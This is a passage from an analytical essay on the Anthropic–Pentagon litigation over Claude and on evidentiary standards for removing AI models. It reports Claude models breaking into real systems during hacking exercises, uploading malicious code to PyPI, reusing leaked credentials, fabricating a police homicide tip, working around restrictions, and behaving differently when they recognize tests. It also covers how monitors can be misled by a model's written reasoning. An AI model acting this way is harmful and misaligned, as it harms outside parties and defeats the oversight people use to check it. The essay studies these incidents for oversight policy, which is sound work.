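| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" | Statute |
| What conduct counts | Covert sabotage or subversion | Manipulation, whatever the motive | Mostly statute |
| Anthropic's control over Claude | None over deployed models, and the Pentagon tests and approves new ones | Training shapes each new version | Partly statute, partly judgment |
| Less intrusive measures | Hegseth asserted there were none without showing any analysis | Hegseth could choose a clean break | Judgment |
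| Motive | Mainly to punish public criticism | Refusal of a contract term | Mostly judgment |
| Hearing before exclusion | Required, because there was no emergency | Not required, because of urgency | Mostly judgment |

Both statutes require the Secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Lin looked for evidence that the Secretary had compared the options, while the majority accepted a general reason for not examining Claude's uses one by one. That reason may justify a broad exclusion, but it does not explain why the Pentagon couldn't simply have stopped buying Claude and told its contractors to stop using it in military work. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, observed that the Pentagon had bypassed ordinary procurement channels in favor of a rarely used statute.

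The courts disagreed about motive partly because their cases differed in scope. Lin also reviewed Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to military contractors, which the government conceded had no statutory basis. Such broad measures are stronger evidence of punishment than the section 4713 exclusion alone.

But the courts also seem to have focused on different speech. The majority denied that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for supporting AI regulation. Lin's finding mainly concerned the company's public criticism of the Pentagon during the negotiations, which Michael had listed as a reason for distrust. The majority could be right about regulation even if this criticism contributed to the exclusion. The government also said in San Francisco that its fear did not depend on the contract, which makes it harder to attribute the decision entirely to a contract term.

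### Does the September ruling fit *Hesai*?

The D.C. Circuit had decided *Hesai* five weeks earlier, and its three-judge panels must normally follow one another's precedents. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records that Anthropic sent the judges a newly issued decision, probably *Hesai*, the day after *Hesai* was decided.

The court requires a particularized explanation for acting without warning, and the Pentagon came closer to providing one here than it had against Hesai. It was using Claude in military operations during an active conflict, and a failure could have endangered lives.

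However, whether the Pentagon needed to act urgently depends on what might have happened if it had given Anthropic the usual 30 days to respond. According to the evidence in the San Francisco case, Anthropic could not have interfered with the deployed models, and the Pentagon could have refused to install new ones. Hegseth had already warned the company of a possible designation on February 24, so the possibility was no longer secret. He also planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. An agency may need to start replacing a product immediately if it depends on it, but it can begin preparing before it makes a final finding against the vendor. The urgency ruling therefore seems difficult to reconcile with *Hesai*, unless an active conflict is a sufficient reason without evidence of what this vendor might do during the delay.

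The ruling on harmless error is easier to distinguish from *Hesai*, because Anthropic had actually responded and Hegseth had rejected its arguments.

Yet his rejection in June is weak evidence of what he would have done in early March. By June he had publicly called the decision final and spent three months defending it in court. A company has a better chance of persuading an official who has not yet committed to a position. If a later rejection always made the missing notice harmless, an agency could exclude a vendor without notice and then excuse the omission by rejecting the vendor's objections.

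### Black boxes and trust

The government's case eventually depended on two claims. The first was that, because AI models are opaque, testing might miss a vulnerability that the vendor had deliberately trained into a new version. The second was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic not to do this.

Neither claim is enough alone. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so opacity could not justify excluding only Anthropic. Distrust of Anthropic would matter less if the Pentagon could fully inspect Claude. Together, the two claims make a more plausible argument, because a buyer who cannot fully inspect a product has to rely more on its maker and could reasonably prefer a vendor it trusts.

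But the Pentagon did more than choose another vendor, and Lin found no articulable basis for suspecting sabotage. The Pentagon had said it was auditing its Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but its lawyers did not claim that the audit had found any wrongdoing. Lin also found no evidence that existing tests would miss a vulnerability introduced by Anthropic. The Pentagon's argument about trust relied largely on Anthropic's contract terms, questions and public statements.

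The litigation therefore gives little guidance on when an agency should remove a model for misconduct. Neither court had to decide whether Claude had leaked data, disobeyed an operator or sabotaged a task. The closest thing to misconduct in the San Francisco record was the CDC's trouble with refused prompts, and nothing suggested that the agency considered the refusals malicious or even negligent. In a misconduct case, the parties would argue about the logs, the causes of the behavior and whether it was likely to recur.

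It is unclear whether section 4713 would cover a model that misbehaved in a way nobody intended, because the statute refers to what a "person" may do to a product. The government might have to argue that the vendor had manipulated the model through training. The majority's view that motive is irrelevant would help with that argument, but the case did not test how far that view extends.

### The appeals

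On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample. The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on November 20.

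On April 2, the government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. That court paused the appeal at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin's August decision has since superseded the temporary injunction, so the government would probably need a separate appeal to challenge her final conclusions. The section 4713 exclusion remains in force, even though Lin has set aside the designation that Hegseth made on the same day under section 3252.

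## How strong should the evidence be?

Neither court in the Claude litigation had to decide how likely it must be that a model is unsafe before an agency may remove it. US law has several standards an agency could borrow, all written for people or companies. They differ mainly in how they balance the risk of removing a sound model against the risk of keeping a faulty one.

### The standards in use

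The lowest standard applies when an agency suspends a contractor. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.4* (2026) requires "adequate evidence" of misconduct and a need for immediate action. Adequate evidence is information that supports a reasonable belief that something happened. Officials should consider how much information they have, how credible it is, and whether anything corroborates the important allegations.

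In *Horne Brothers Inc v. R Laird* (1972), Judge Leventhal compared the adequate evidence needed to suspend a contractor to the probable cause that police need for an arrest. It must be more than "uncorroborated suspicion or accusation". The Pentagon had suspended Horne Brothers, which lost a ship repair contract three weeks later. The rules at the time let a suspension run for 18 months or more without a hearing. Leventhal accepted about one month without a hearing, after which the government would usually have to let the contractor answer. The weak standard was tolerable partly because the suspension would be short.

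Debarment requires a preponderance of the evidence, meaning "more likely than not", unless a conviction or civil judgment has already settled the facts. The "clear and convincing" standard is higher than a preponderance but lower than the criminal standard. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) cites a survey of federal judges who on average put a preponderance at about 55 percent and clear and convincing evidence at about 75 percent.

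The clearance rule that doubt counts against access is different because it applies only after the judge has settled the facts. According to the *Egan* opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, clearance decisions "should err, if they must, on the side of denials".

"Substantial evidence" is usually a test for reviewers, not another step on the same scale. In *Thorogood v. Navy* (2026), the Federal Circuit applies it to decisions of the board that hears federal employees' appeals. The reviewer asks whether a reasonable person could accept the evidence as adequate. An appeal decision published by the Department of Defense (2008) called this standard "something less than the weight of the evidence".

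Suppose an official finds it more likely than not that a model leaked a file. A reviewer who puts the probability at 40 percent may still have to uphold the finding, because the reviewer's test is only whether substantial evidence supports it. If the official had used that test too, the agency could have removed the model without anybody believing that it probably leaked the file. Clearance hearings are an exception, since the government's initial burden there is also substantial evidence, as Jones notes. A decision can still fail the test on appeal. In the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 25-00026* (2026), the Appeal Board reversed a judge who had granted a clearance, partly because the record did not support several of his findings.

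| Standard | Typical use | What the decision-maker asks |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate evidence | Suspending a contractor | Is there a reasonable, supported belief that it happened? |
| Preponderance | Debarring a contractor | Is it more likely than not? |
| Clear and convincing | Committing someone to a mental hospital | Is it highly probable? |
| Doubt counts against access | Security clearances | After all the evidence, does any doubt remain about giving access? |
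| Substantial evidence | Usually review of an earlier decision | Could a reasonable person have reached this finding? |

### Who bears the risk of a mistake

The U.S. Supreme Court explained the purpose of these standards in *Addington v. Texas* (1979). Frank Addington's mother had asked a Texas court to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely. He admitted that he was mentally ill but denied that he was dangerous. The Texas Supreme Court thought a preponderance of the evidence was enough to confine him.

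Chief Justice Burger disagreed. A standard of proof, he wrote, serves to "allocate the risk of error between the litigants". The two sides share that risk about equally in a lawsuit over money, while society takes on almost all of it in a criminal trial. Because a mistake could hurt Addington much more than the state, he should not have to share the risk equally, so Texas needed at least clear and convincing evidence.

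The Court declined to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt because psychiatrists could rarely be that certain, and the state might have been unable to commit people who badly needed treatment. AI models raise the same problem, since an agency can rarely prove that a model will misbehave and a vendor can rarely prove that it never will.

*Addington* doesn't entitle vendors to the higher standard, since losing a contract is much less serious than losing one's freedom. But Burger noted that some jurisdictions require clear and convincing evidence in fraud cases to protect defendants' reputations. That would be a reasonable standard when an agency accuses a vendor of deliberately planting a backdoor, which is more damaging than saying only that its model is unreliable.

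### A threshold from two costs

To make the division of risk exact, let *p* be the probability that the model is unsafe for the access it has, *R* the harm from wrongly removing that access, and *K* the harm from wrongly keeping it.

- Removal is a mistake only if the model is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *R*.
- Keeping the model is a mistake only if it is unsafe, so the expected cost is *p* × *K*.

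Removal is better when *p* × *K* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *R*. Rearranging gives the threshold:

*p* > *R* / (*R* + *K*)

If wrongly keeping the model would be nine times as bad as wrongly removing it, then *R* = 1 and *K* = 9, and the agency should remove it once *p* passes 10 percent. If wrongly removing it would be four times as bad as wrongly keeping it, then *R* = 4 and *K* = 1, and the threshold for removal is 80 percent.

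Both losses are measured against the correct decision. If the model is unsafe, the correct decision is to replace it, so *K* is the harm from keeping the model minus what the agency would have paid for a replacement.

The formula is a standard result. *On Rational Jurisprudence* (2022) discusses a version for criminal convictions, and *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) derives one for deciding whether a donated kidney should stay in the normal allocation sequence. The formula also shows how bad a given standard implies each mistake is. A 50 percent standard implies that the two mistakes are equally bad, and a 75 percent standard implies that wrongful removal is three times as bad as the other mistake. The clearance rule implies that wrongly giving access is far worse than wrongly refusing it. If "any doubt" were taken literally, the threshold would be zero and nobody would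 have a clearance.

Suspension and revocation can have different thresholds for the same model. A two-week suspension does fairly little harm to the vendor of a sound model, while leaving a faulty model running could do a lot of damage, so a threshold near 10 percent may be sensible. Once the model is off, waiting another week before revoking its access is much less dangerous. *K* is now small and *R* is large, which could justify a threshold of 80 percent.

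This reasoning no longer applies once the investigation ends and the agency must either revoke access or restore it in full. *K* then goes back up. An agency that still required 80 percent would restore access to a model that had a 70 percent chance of being faulty.

An agency can benefit from a third option besides leaving a model alone or removing it. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) analyzes a judge who can release a defendant, detain them or release them under supervision. An agency could similarly keep a model but require a person to approve every file transfer. Suppose *R* = 6 and *K* = 9, and suppose supervision always adds a loss of 1 and prevents two-thirds of the harm. The agency should then leave the model alone if the probability is below about 17 percent, supervise it between 17 and 56 percent, and remove it above that. Without supervision, the agency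 should remove it above 40 percent.

### One alarm, then another

The agency needs an estimate of *p* to use a threshold. Suppose 2 percent of deployments have a serious fault, and a monitoring test raises an alarm in 90 percent of the faulty deployments and 5 percent of the sound ones.

Out of 10,000 deployments, 200 are faulty, and 180 of those set off the alarm. The other 9,800 are sound, but 490 of them set it off too. So only 180 of the 670 alarms, or about 27 percent, are correct. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, and the result is low because sound deployments are much more common than faulty ones.

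The agency then runs a second, independent test of the same quality on those 670 deployments. This test flags 162 of the 180 faulty ones and about 25 of the 490 sound ones, so a deployment flagged by both tests has about an 87 percent chance of being faulty.

With thresholds of 10 percent for suspension and 80 percent for revocation, the first alarm justifies only a suspension, and the second justifies revocation. The agency would suspend 490 sound deployments but revoke access for only about 25 of them. Requiring two alarms would also let 38 of the 200 faulty deployments escape revocation, compared with 20 if one alarm were enough.

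A single test would have to be very good to replace the second one. An alarm's strength depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often it goes off when there is a fault than when there isn't. Here the ratio is 90 divided by 5, or 18. Pollanen calculates that at a 2 percent base rate, an alarm needs a ratio of 49 to be right half the time and 147 to be right three-quarters of the time. The ratios of independent alarms multiply, so two alarms with a ratio of 18 have a combined ratio of 324.

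The base rate matters just as much. If only 0.2 percent of deployments were faulty, the first alarm would raise the probability of a fault to about 3.5 percent and the second would raise it to about 39 percent, so neither would reach its threshold. An agency that doesn't record its past faults will have to guess the base rate, and it should say so.

It is also unclear whether a court would accept a 27 percent probability as a "reasonable belief" that a fault exists, so the formula can justify a suspension that the procurement rules might not allow. An agency would be wise to check the logs for corroborating evidence before suspending a vendor over a single alarm. Switching off one of its own deployments for a day is different, because the agency can ordinarily do that without suspending the vendor.

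### When the alarms share a cause

The jump from 27 to 87 percent depends on the two alarms being independent, meaning that if the model is sound, a false alarm on one test does not make a false alarm on the other more likely. Otherwise, the agency counts the same evidence twice. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that multiplying the odds is correct only under this kind of condition.

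Suppose both tests read the same log, and a nightly backup job makes the model appear to be copying restricted files. If the second test only repeats the first, the probability that the model is faulty stays at 27 percent. If the second test also gives a false alarm half the time that the first one does, its likelihood ratio falls from 18 to 1.8, and the two alarms together put the probability at only about 40 percent. That might be enough to continue a suspension, but it doesn't show that the model is probably faulty. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) make a similar point in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* about measurements of people, which may agree only because they share an institution's bias.

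A manager can also make the opposite mistake and underestimate the chance of a fault. Suppose two offices each see a different, independent alarm, and each correctly reports a 27 percent chance of a fault. The combined chance is 87 percent, because each office started from the same 2 percent base rate and added its own evidence. A manager who averaged the two reports would wrongly conclude that the chance is still 27 percent.

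The agency also has to count the tests that raised no alarm. Two alarms from two tests are strong evidence of a fault, but two alarms from 20 independent tests would suggest that the model is sound, since a faulty model should have set off about 18. An agency that distrusts a vendor may test that vendor's model more often than others, and if it reports only the alarms, the model will look worse simply because it was tested more.

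Pollanen describes a related problem in predicting violent crime. People in heavily policed areas have more "risk factors" on record, even if they would never offend. In one calculated example, 3 percent of people in each of two groups offended, but a high-risk flag was right 64 percent of the time in the less policed group and 11 percent of the time in the other.

### Objections to the threshold

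Some of the harms are hard to measure. Nobody knows exactly how much harm a leaked intelligence report does, or how to compare it with a vendor's lost sales. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) observes that any decision threshold reflects how someone values the different errors. This is true of the legal standards too. An agency can't avoid that judgment by refusing to estimate the harms, because picking 50 percent still treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

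The agency needs only a rough ratio, and it can check whether its decision would change within a plausible range. Mukundan and colleagues recommend this kind of check when evidence supports only a range of values. If wrongly keeping the model is between 3 and 20 times as bad as wrongly suspending it, the threshold is between 5 and 25 percent, so a 27 percent probability is enough to suspend it anywhere in that range. If wrongly revoking access is between 2 and 10 times as bad as waiting, the threshold is between 67 and 91 percent. An 87 percent probability may not be enough to revoke access, so the agency should run another test if it can.

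A more basic objection is that standards of proof may not be probabilities. On one view, a court compares the competing explanations and chooses the more plausible one. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) replies that probabilities can express the same comparison. In a case about a model, the practical difference is probably small, because on either view the decision-maker has to compare a fault in the weights with other explanations, such as a bad prompt or a misleading log.

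Catastrophic harm is a more difficult problem. If *K* is a million times *R*, the threshold is about one in a million, and an agency would have to remove every model it has. Part of the answer is that *p* and *K* must describe the same event, so a 27 percent chance of some serious fault can't be used as the probability of a catastrophe. The agency should also consider what will replace the model, because removal prevents very little if the replacement carries a similar risk. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other opaque models.

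Limiting what the model can reach is often a better way to reduce *K*. For a few uses, such as launching nuclear weapons, even a tiny probability of failure may be too much. But that is a reason to keep all models of that kind away from the task, which the agency can do without finding fault with a particular vendor.

Officials may also exaggerate *K*, because people will blame them for a leak but probably not for a vendor's lost revenue. Agencies could make this harder by setting harm ratios for broad types of access before any incident occurs, and by having someone other than the investigator estimate the harm. A reviewer can also compare the estimate with what the agency did. Hegseth's plan to keep using Claude for up to six months was hard to reconcile with a claim that every day of use was intolerable. These checks are imperfect, since officials can still choose the category that suits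 them and courts may defer to that choice. Vendors also have a strong reason to exaggerate *R*.

### Who should have to prove it?

The burden of persuasion matters more when the standard is far from 50 percent. Suppose the standard is 75 percent and the evidence gives a 27 percent chance of a fault. If the agency must prove the fault, it loses. If the vendor must prove that the model is sound, the vendor loses too, because it can show only a 73 percent chance of that. Every case between 25 and 75 percent depends on who has the burden, and there could be many such cases with opaque models.

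The main argument for placing the burden of proof on the vendor is that the vendor knows how it trained the model. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) makes this argument about developers suspected of training on infringing material, relying on a patent law rule for hidden manufacturing processes. Once a patent holder makes a threshold showing, the accused manufacturer has to prove that it used a different process. Similarly, under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the agency must first establish a cause for debarment, and the contractor must then show that it is now responsible and that debarment is unnecessary.

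But the vendor often has only part of the information. An agency that runs the model on its own network has the prompts, tool permissions and logs. Anthropic could not directly see what the Pentagon did with Claude. *Acting with AI* (2026), which is mainly about developers' liability, would let courts respond to missing logs by drawing unfavorable conclusions about whoever controlled the logging, or by shifting the burden of proof to them. By the same reasoning, an agency that kept no logs should not be able to demand that the vendor explain the incident.

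*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) recommends the approach used in aviation, where a system counts as invalid until somebody demonstrates that it is valid. The paper places the burden of showing continued validity on the deployer, which in government is often the same agency that wants the model removed, so it doesn't clearly support putting the burden on vendors. The approach is more persuasive for the original approval, when a vendor is asking for access and the agency has no record of the model in use. After the agency has tested and approved a version, it is reasonable to ask what has changed.

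The burden of proof should therefore be divided between the agency and the vendor. To revoke access, the agency should have to prove by a preponderance of the evidence that the incident happened and that the model caused it, rather than the agency's own setup. The vendor should then have to disclose relevant information that only it has, such as whether its own tests had shown the same fault. If it refuses without explanation, the decision-maker could hold that against it. The vendor should also have to support any claim that it has corrected the cause.

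Classified access is the hardest case for this division, because the clearance system leaves the employee with the ultimate burden. An appeal decision published by the Department of Defense (2019) found that a judge was wrong to make the government prove more than the disputed facts. An agency could apply the same rule to a model that handles secrets, but it would still have to prove the disputed incident first. Otherwise, an accusation alone could create a doubt, and the vendor would have to disprove a fault that nobody had shown.

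## What can count as evidence against a model?

Before an agency can use an incident as evidence against a model, it must show what happened and what caused it. Software leaves records, so the event is often easy to prove, but the cause is harder to establish. In 2026, Anthropic changed its explanation of one group of incidents within six weeks, although it had trained the models and could rerun the events.

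Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises. Each model had to find a secret piece of text on a fictional company's machine. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the code, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

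### Logs and incident reports

An activity log, or transcript, is usually the best evidence of what a model did. It contains the model's instructions, its output, every action it took through a software tool, and the result of each action. Whoever runs the system holds the log, so the vendor has it for a hosted model and the agency has it for a model on an isolated network.

Logs are much weaker evidence that nothing else happened. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, the company found transcripts that the search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. A vendor that reports no similar incidents should therefore say which logs it searched and how.

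Reports from the people affected can confirm what a log shows and how much harm followed, but they do not always notice an incident. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three companies in the first group of incidents had not noticed.

An agency that simply counted a model's entries in a public incident database could mistake research for misconduct. For example, the OECD's *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents and hazards, concerns a laboratory study that caused no real-world harm. An AI wrote the entry's summary.

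### The model's own explanation

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators can question them afterward. Anthropic's first account of the incidents relied heavily on Claude's written reasoning, in which Claude repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. In July, the company classified the incidents as operational errors, not alignment failures, according to the news site The Decoder. By September, it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased and that the company should not have inferred Claude's beliefs from its statements alone.

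In one experiment, Anthropic showed the results that Mythos 5 had received from its tools, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79 percent of them likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so after only about 1 percent of its actions. Mythos 5 could evidently recognize the signs, but Anthropic found no evidence that it was deliberately lying. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the model "should have known" the systems were real than that it did know.

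Its answers were also unstable. It acknowledged possible real-world harm 13 percent of the time in ordinary questioning and 27 percent of the time when the investigators described the question as a private note. An investigator can ask a model the same question hundreds of times in different words and measure how much the answer changes, which a clearance judge cannot do with a witness.

Martin and Mercer warn against treating a model's written reasoning as a literal record of how it reached a conclusion, though they add that people's explanations of their own behavior may be no more reliable. The reasoning can also influence whoever reads it. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50 percent when it saw only the actions and their results. Reviewers would do well to judge the actions before reading the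 explanation.

### Running the incident again

An investigator can test an explanation for a model's action by restarting the model partway through the transcript, changing one thing, and counting how often the model repeats the action. This requires the exact model version, so an agency without its own copy needs the vendor's cooperation.

When Anthropic made the signs of a real network more obvious, Mythos 5 admitted more often that the network might be real, but it carried on about as often as before. It abandoned its original route for uploading the code only when it received an explicit message that the system was on the public internet. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise covered it, but clues that nobody had authorized the attack made it significantly less likely to continue.

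These results suggest different remedies. Clearer information about authorization might have been enough for Opus 4.7. Reminding Mythos 5 of the permitted targets stopped the harmful behavior 90 percent of the time when the reminder came immediately before the action, but only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. An agency therefore could not safely rely on a single reminder at the start of a long task.

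Reruns can also show that a good outcome was lucky. An internal research model stopped its attack once it identified the systems as real, but in most reruns it kept going. A few clean reruns are weak evidence that a model won't repeat a harmful action. If it repeats the action 5 percent of the time, there is a 60 percent chance that ten independent reruns will all be clean. An investigator would need 59 reruns to bring that chance below 5 percent.

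A rerun still only approximates the original run. Another model often has to simulate the tools' responses, and the investigator's edits may look artificial. Restarting midway also leaves the model's earlier misbehavior in the transcript, which may encourage more of it.

### Tests that the model may recognize

Vendors, outside evaluators and agencies can test a model in situations they choose. Anthropic, for example, built a simulated version of the hacking exercise and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1.

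The comparison is more informative than the percentages. An automated tester was trying to provoke misbehavior, and nobody knows how often similar conditions arise in ordinary use. Anthropic also used AI models to grade the results and could not check every grade by hand. It has more confidence in the differences between conditions than in the absolute rates.

Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, which can make them look safer than they are. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a passage from Claude Haiku 4.5's system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. In it, Anthropic declined to give full results for one set of extreme scenarios because the model had often said that it was being evaluated, and the company did not trust its behavior there to represent what it would do in reality. In May 2026, heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* reported that every Claude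 model since Haiku 4.5 had received full marks on Anthropic's test for blackmail and similar conduct, but those marks are weaker evidence of safety if the models knew they were being tested.

The monitoring test from the earlier calculation caught 90 percent of faulty deployments and wrongly flagged 5 percent of sound ones, so a sound deployment was 9.5 times as likely to pass as a faulty one. If faulty models recognize the test half the time and always pass when they do, they pass 55 percent of the time overall. A sound deployment is then only about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a faulty one, so a pass is weak evidence that a deployment is sound.

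Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous. In every simulated run where Mythos 5 did severe harm, it had correctly called at least part of the situation fake. It might have behaved better if it had thought real people were involved. But it had also called its surroundings simulated while it attacked real companies, so an agency could not dismiss the test results on the ground that the model had recognized the test.

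An agency should therefore record any sign that a model recognized a test, and compare the results with logs of real use. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models in the particular circumstances where they will work, which should also make the results more relevant to the access in question. But the agency should not treat the possibility of recognition as proof of a fault. If it did, a clean result would count against the model just as a bad one does, and no test could help the vendor. The Pentagon's "black box" argument has the same weakness when its only support is the model's opacity.

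### What only the vendor can disclose

Some facts are available only from the vendor. Anthropic revealed that it had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. It released the other version because employees found it more usable. Anthropic now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misbehavior. An agency could not have learned this from its own logs, and the admission is fairly credible because it is embarrassing.

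But a vendor chooses what to publish. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the company's October report on unintended actions does not give the number of incidents or transcripts reviewed, or the share of runs affected, so nobody outside the company can calculate a rate from it. Anthropic says in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that it withheld details partly to protect vulnerable systems and partly because the affected organizations asked it to. Those are good reasons not to publish the details, but they don't rule out showing them to a confidential reviewer.

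A vendor's summary may also be inconsistent with its data. The September assessment describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its restricted test environment, but the accompanying chart shows a figure of 59 percent for Mythos 5 and 70 percent for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the hacking incidents independently, with access to transcripts and employees, for an initial eight weeks.

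### Attribution

Attribution means working out which part of a system caused a harmful action. An agency needs to know this before it can choose a remedy.

| Source of the problem | Evidence that would point to it | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The action recurs with different prompts and tools | Replace or retrain the model version |
| The surrounding software | The same weights behave properly in another product | Repair the software or restore an earlier release |
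| The deployer's instructions | The action stops when the instructions change | Rewrite them |
| Excessive permissions | The task did not require the access that made the harm possible | Remove that access |
| Hostile input | The action follows text that an outsider planted | Block the input and replace any exposed credentials |

An incident often has several causes. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blames the incidents on misconfigured exercises and says that no model decided to break out. Anthropic agrees that the incidents would not have happened on an isolated network. The misconfiguration explains how Mythos 5 reached the internet, but not why it uploaded malicious code after seeing so many signs that the internet was real, so its weights were also a cause.

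Hostile input can also make the categories harder to separate. Martin and Mercer note that attackers may use poisoned datasets as well as hidden prompts. Poisoned training data changes the model's weights, so an agency might have to replace the model version even though the vendor was also a victim.

When a model's misbehavior has several causes, an agency can ask what risk would remain after it corrected its own contribution. If the model misbehaved only because an administrator gave it an unnecessary internet connection, closing the connection may be enough. If the agency needs the model to work online, it also has to fix the problem in the model's weights.

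### The Philadelphia tip

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a simpler incident, but its cause is still uncertain. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled out the tip form and wrote that it might have information about a real case.

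Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms. The model claimed to recall "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the perpetrator.

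The evidence that the model submitted a false murder tip is strong, because the submission appears in both Anthropic's logs and the police department's tip records, and neither organization controlled the other's records. The cause is less certain. Anthropic's instructions left a gap, and the model had live access to sites where a mistake could affect other people. But the gap doesn't explain well why the model invented a sighting. A false murder tip could waste detectives' time or implicate an innocent person, so the ban on destructive submissions arguably already covered it. This suggests a problem in the weights as well as in the instructions and access. The published accounts give no sign of hostile input.

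Anthropic attributes most of the behavior in its October report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. That explanation doesn't fit the tip well, since no restriction appears to have blocked the task. Reruns could show whether Haiku 4.5 still submits the form when the instructions clearly prohibit it, and whether it invents evidence on other pages.

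Similar incidents are useful as evidence only if their causes are similar. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August after practice environments failed to load. As in the Haiku 4.5 case, forms reached a live government site, but the trigger was different. An agency should not count the visa incidents against Haiku 4.5 unless it can confirm from the logs that the same version was responsible.

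Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. The company notified the police nine days later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police had not known about the tip until then because their system had marked it as spam, and they called the delay "unacceptable".

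Rijo's account helps explain the first part. Anthropic began its review in July with hacking exercises, where it expected the most serious problems, and only later included other tests with internet access. The long delay is evidence of a weakness in Anthropic's monitoring. The delay does not make the model more likely to invent another tip, and removing Haiku 4.5 would not fix the monitoring.

It is clearer who was responsible than what caused the incident. Anthropic was both the vendor and the deployer, so it trained the model, wrote the instructions, provided the internet access and kept the logs. Whichever of these contributed most, no customer shares the blame. If an agency had given the model the same instructions and access, it would have shared responsibility and had its own duty to check the logs. The harm was small only because the spam filter happened to limit it, so the small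 harm is weak evidence in the model's favor.

### Which copies and versions does the evidence cover?

Suppose another agency uses Haiku 4.5 offline to summarize files. The agency has reason to check the summaries for invented facts, but the model cannot submit a form to anyone. Whether the Philadelphia incident counts against this deployment depends on the unit of judgment, which is what the agency makes a finding about. That unit should ordinarily be one model version in one configuration, meaning the weights together with the instructions, software, tools, permissions and safeguards.

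If investigators trace a fault to the weights, the finding applies to every copy of that version, at least where similar conditions could arise. But a finding that the fault came from a tool or prompt applies only to deployments that share it. The agency may have reason to check other deployments, but it needs more evidence before it acts against them.

Repeated incidents can look more independent than they are. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs of one exercise, all with the same setup error. These runs are good evidence that the behavior repeats under those conditions, but they are not equivalent to four incidents at four agencies.

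Evidence about one version of a model is weaker evidence about related versions. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, for example, had rates of 82 and 33 percent in the simulated hacking exercise. Anthropic's separate report on sabotage risk (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. An agency that finds a fault in one version could test related versions before deciding whether to remove them.

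A product's configuration can change while its name stays the same. Fortune (2026) reported in June that developers had complained about unannounced changes that they said had made Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, worse. The models in the hacking incidents also differed from released products. They ran without the safeguards that Anthropic includes in those products, and one of the four was an early version of Opus 4.6 that the company never released in that form. Anthropic's later tests indicated that the safeguards on another product, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The incidents are therefore better evidence of what the weights can do than of what a customer's product would have done.

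Clearance cases judge people individually, so Ross had to assess the Air Force engineer separately from the rest of his team. Copies of a model version have no separate characters to assess, so evidence about one copy is much more useful against another than it would be with people. An agency has to assess the individual deployment instead, and should ask whether the feature that caused the incident is present in this system and what the model can access there.

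### Preserving the evidence

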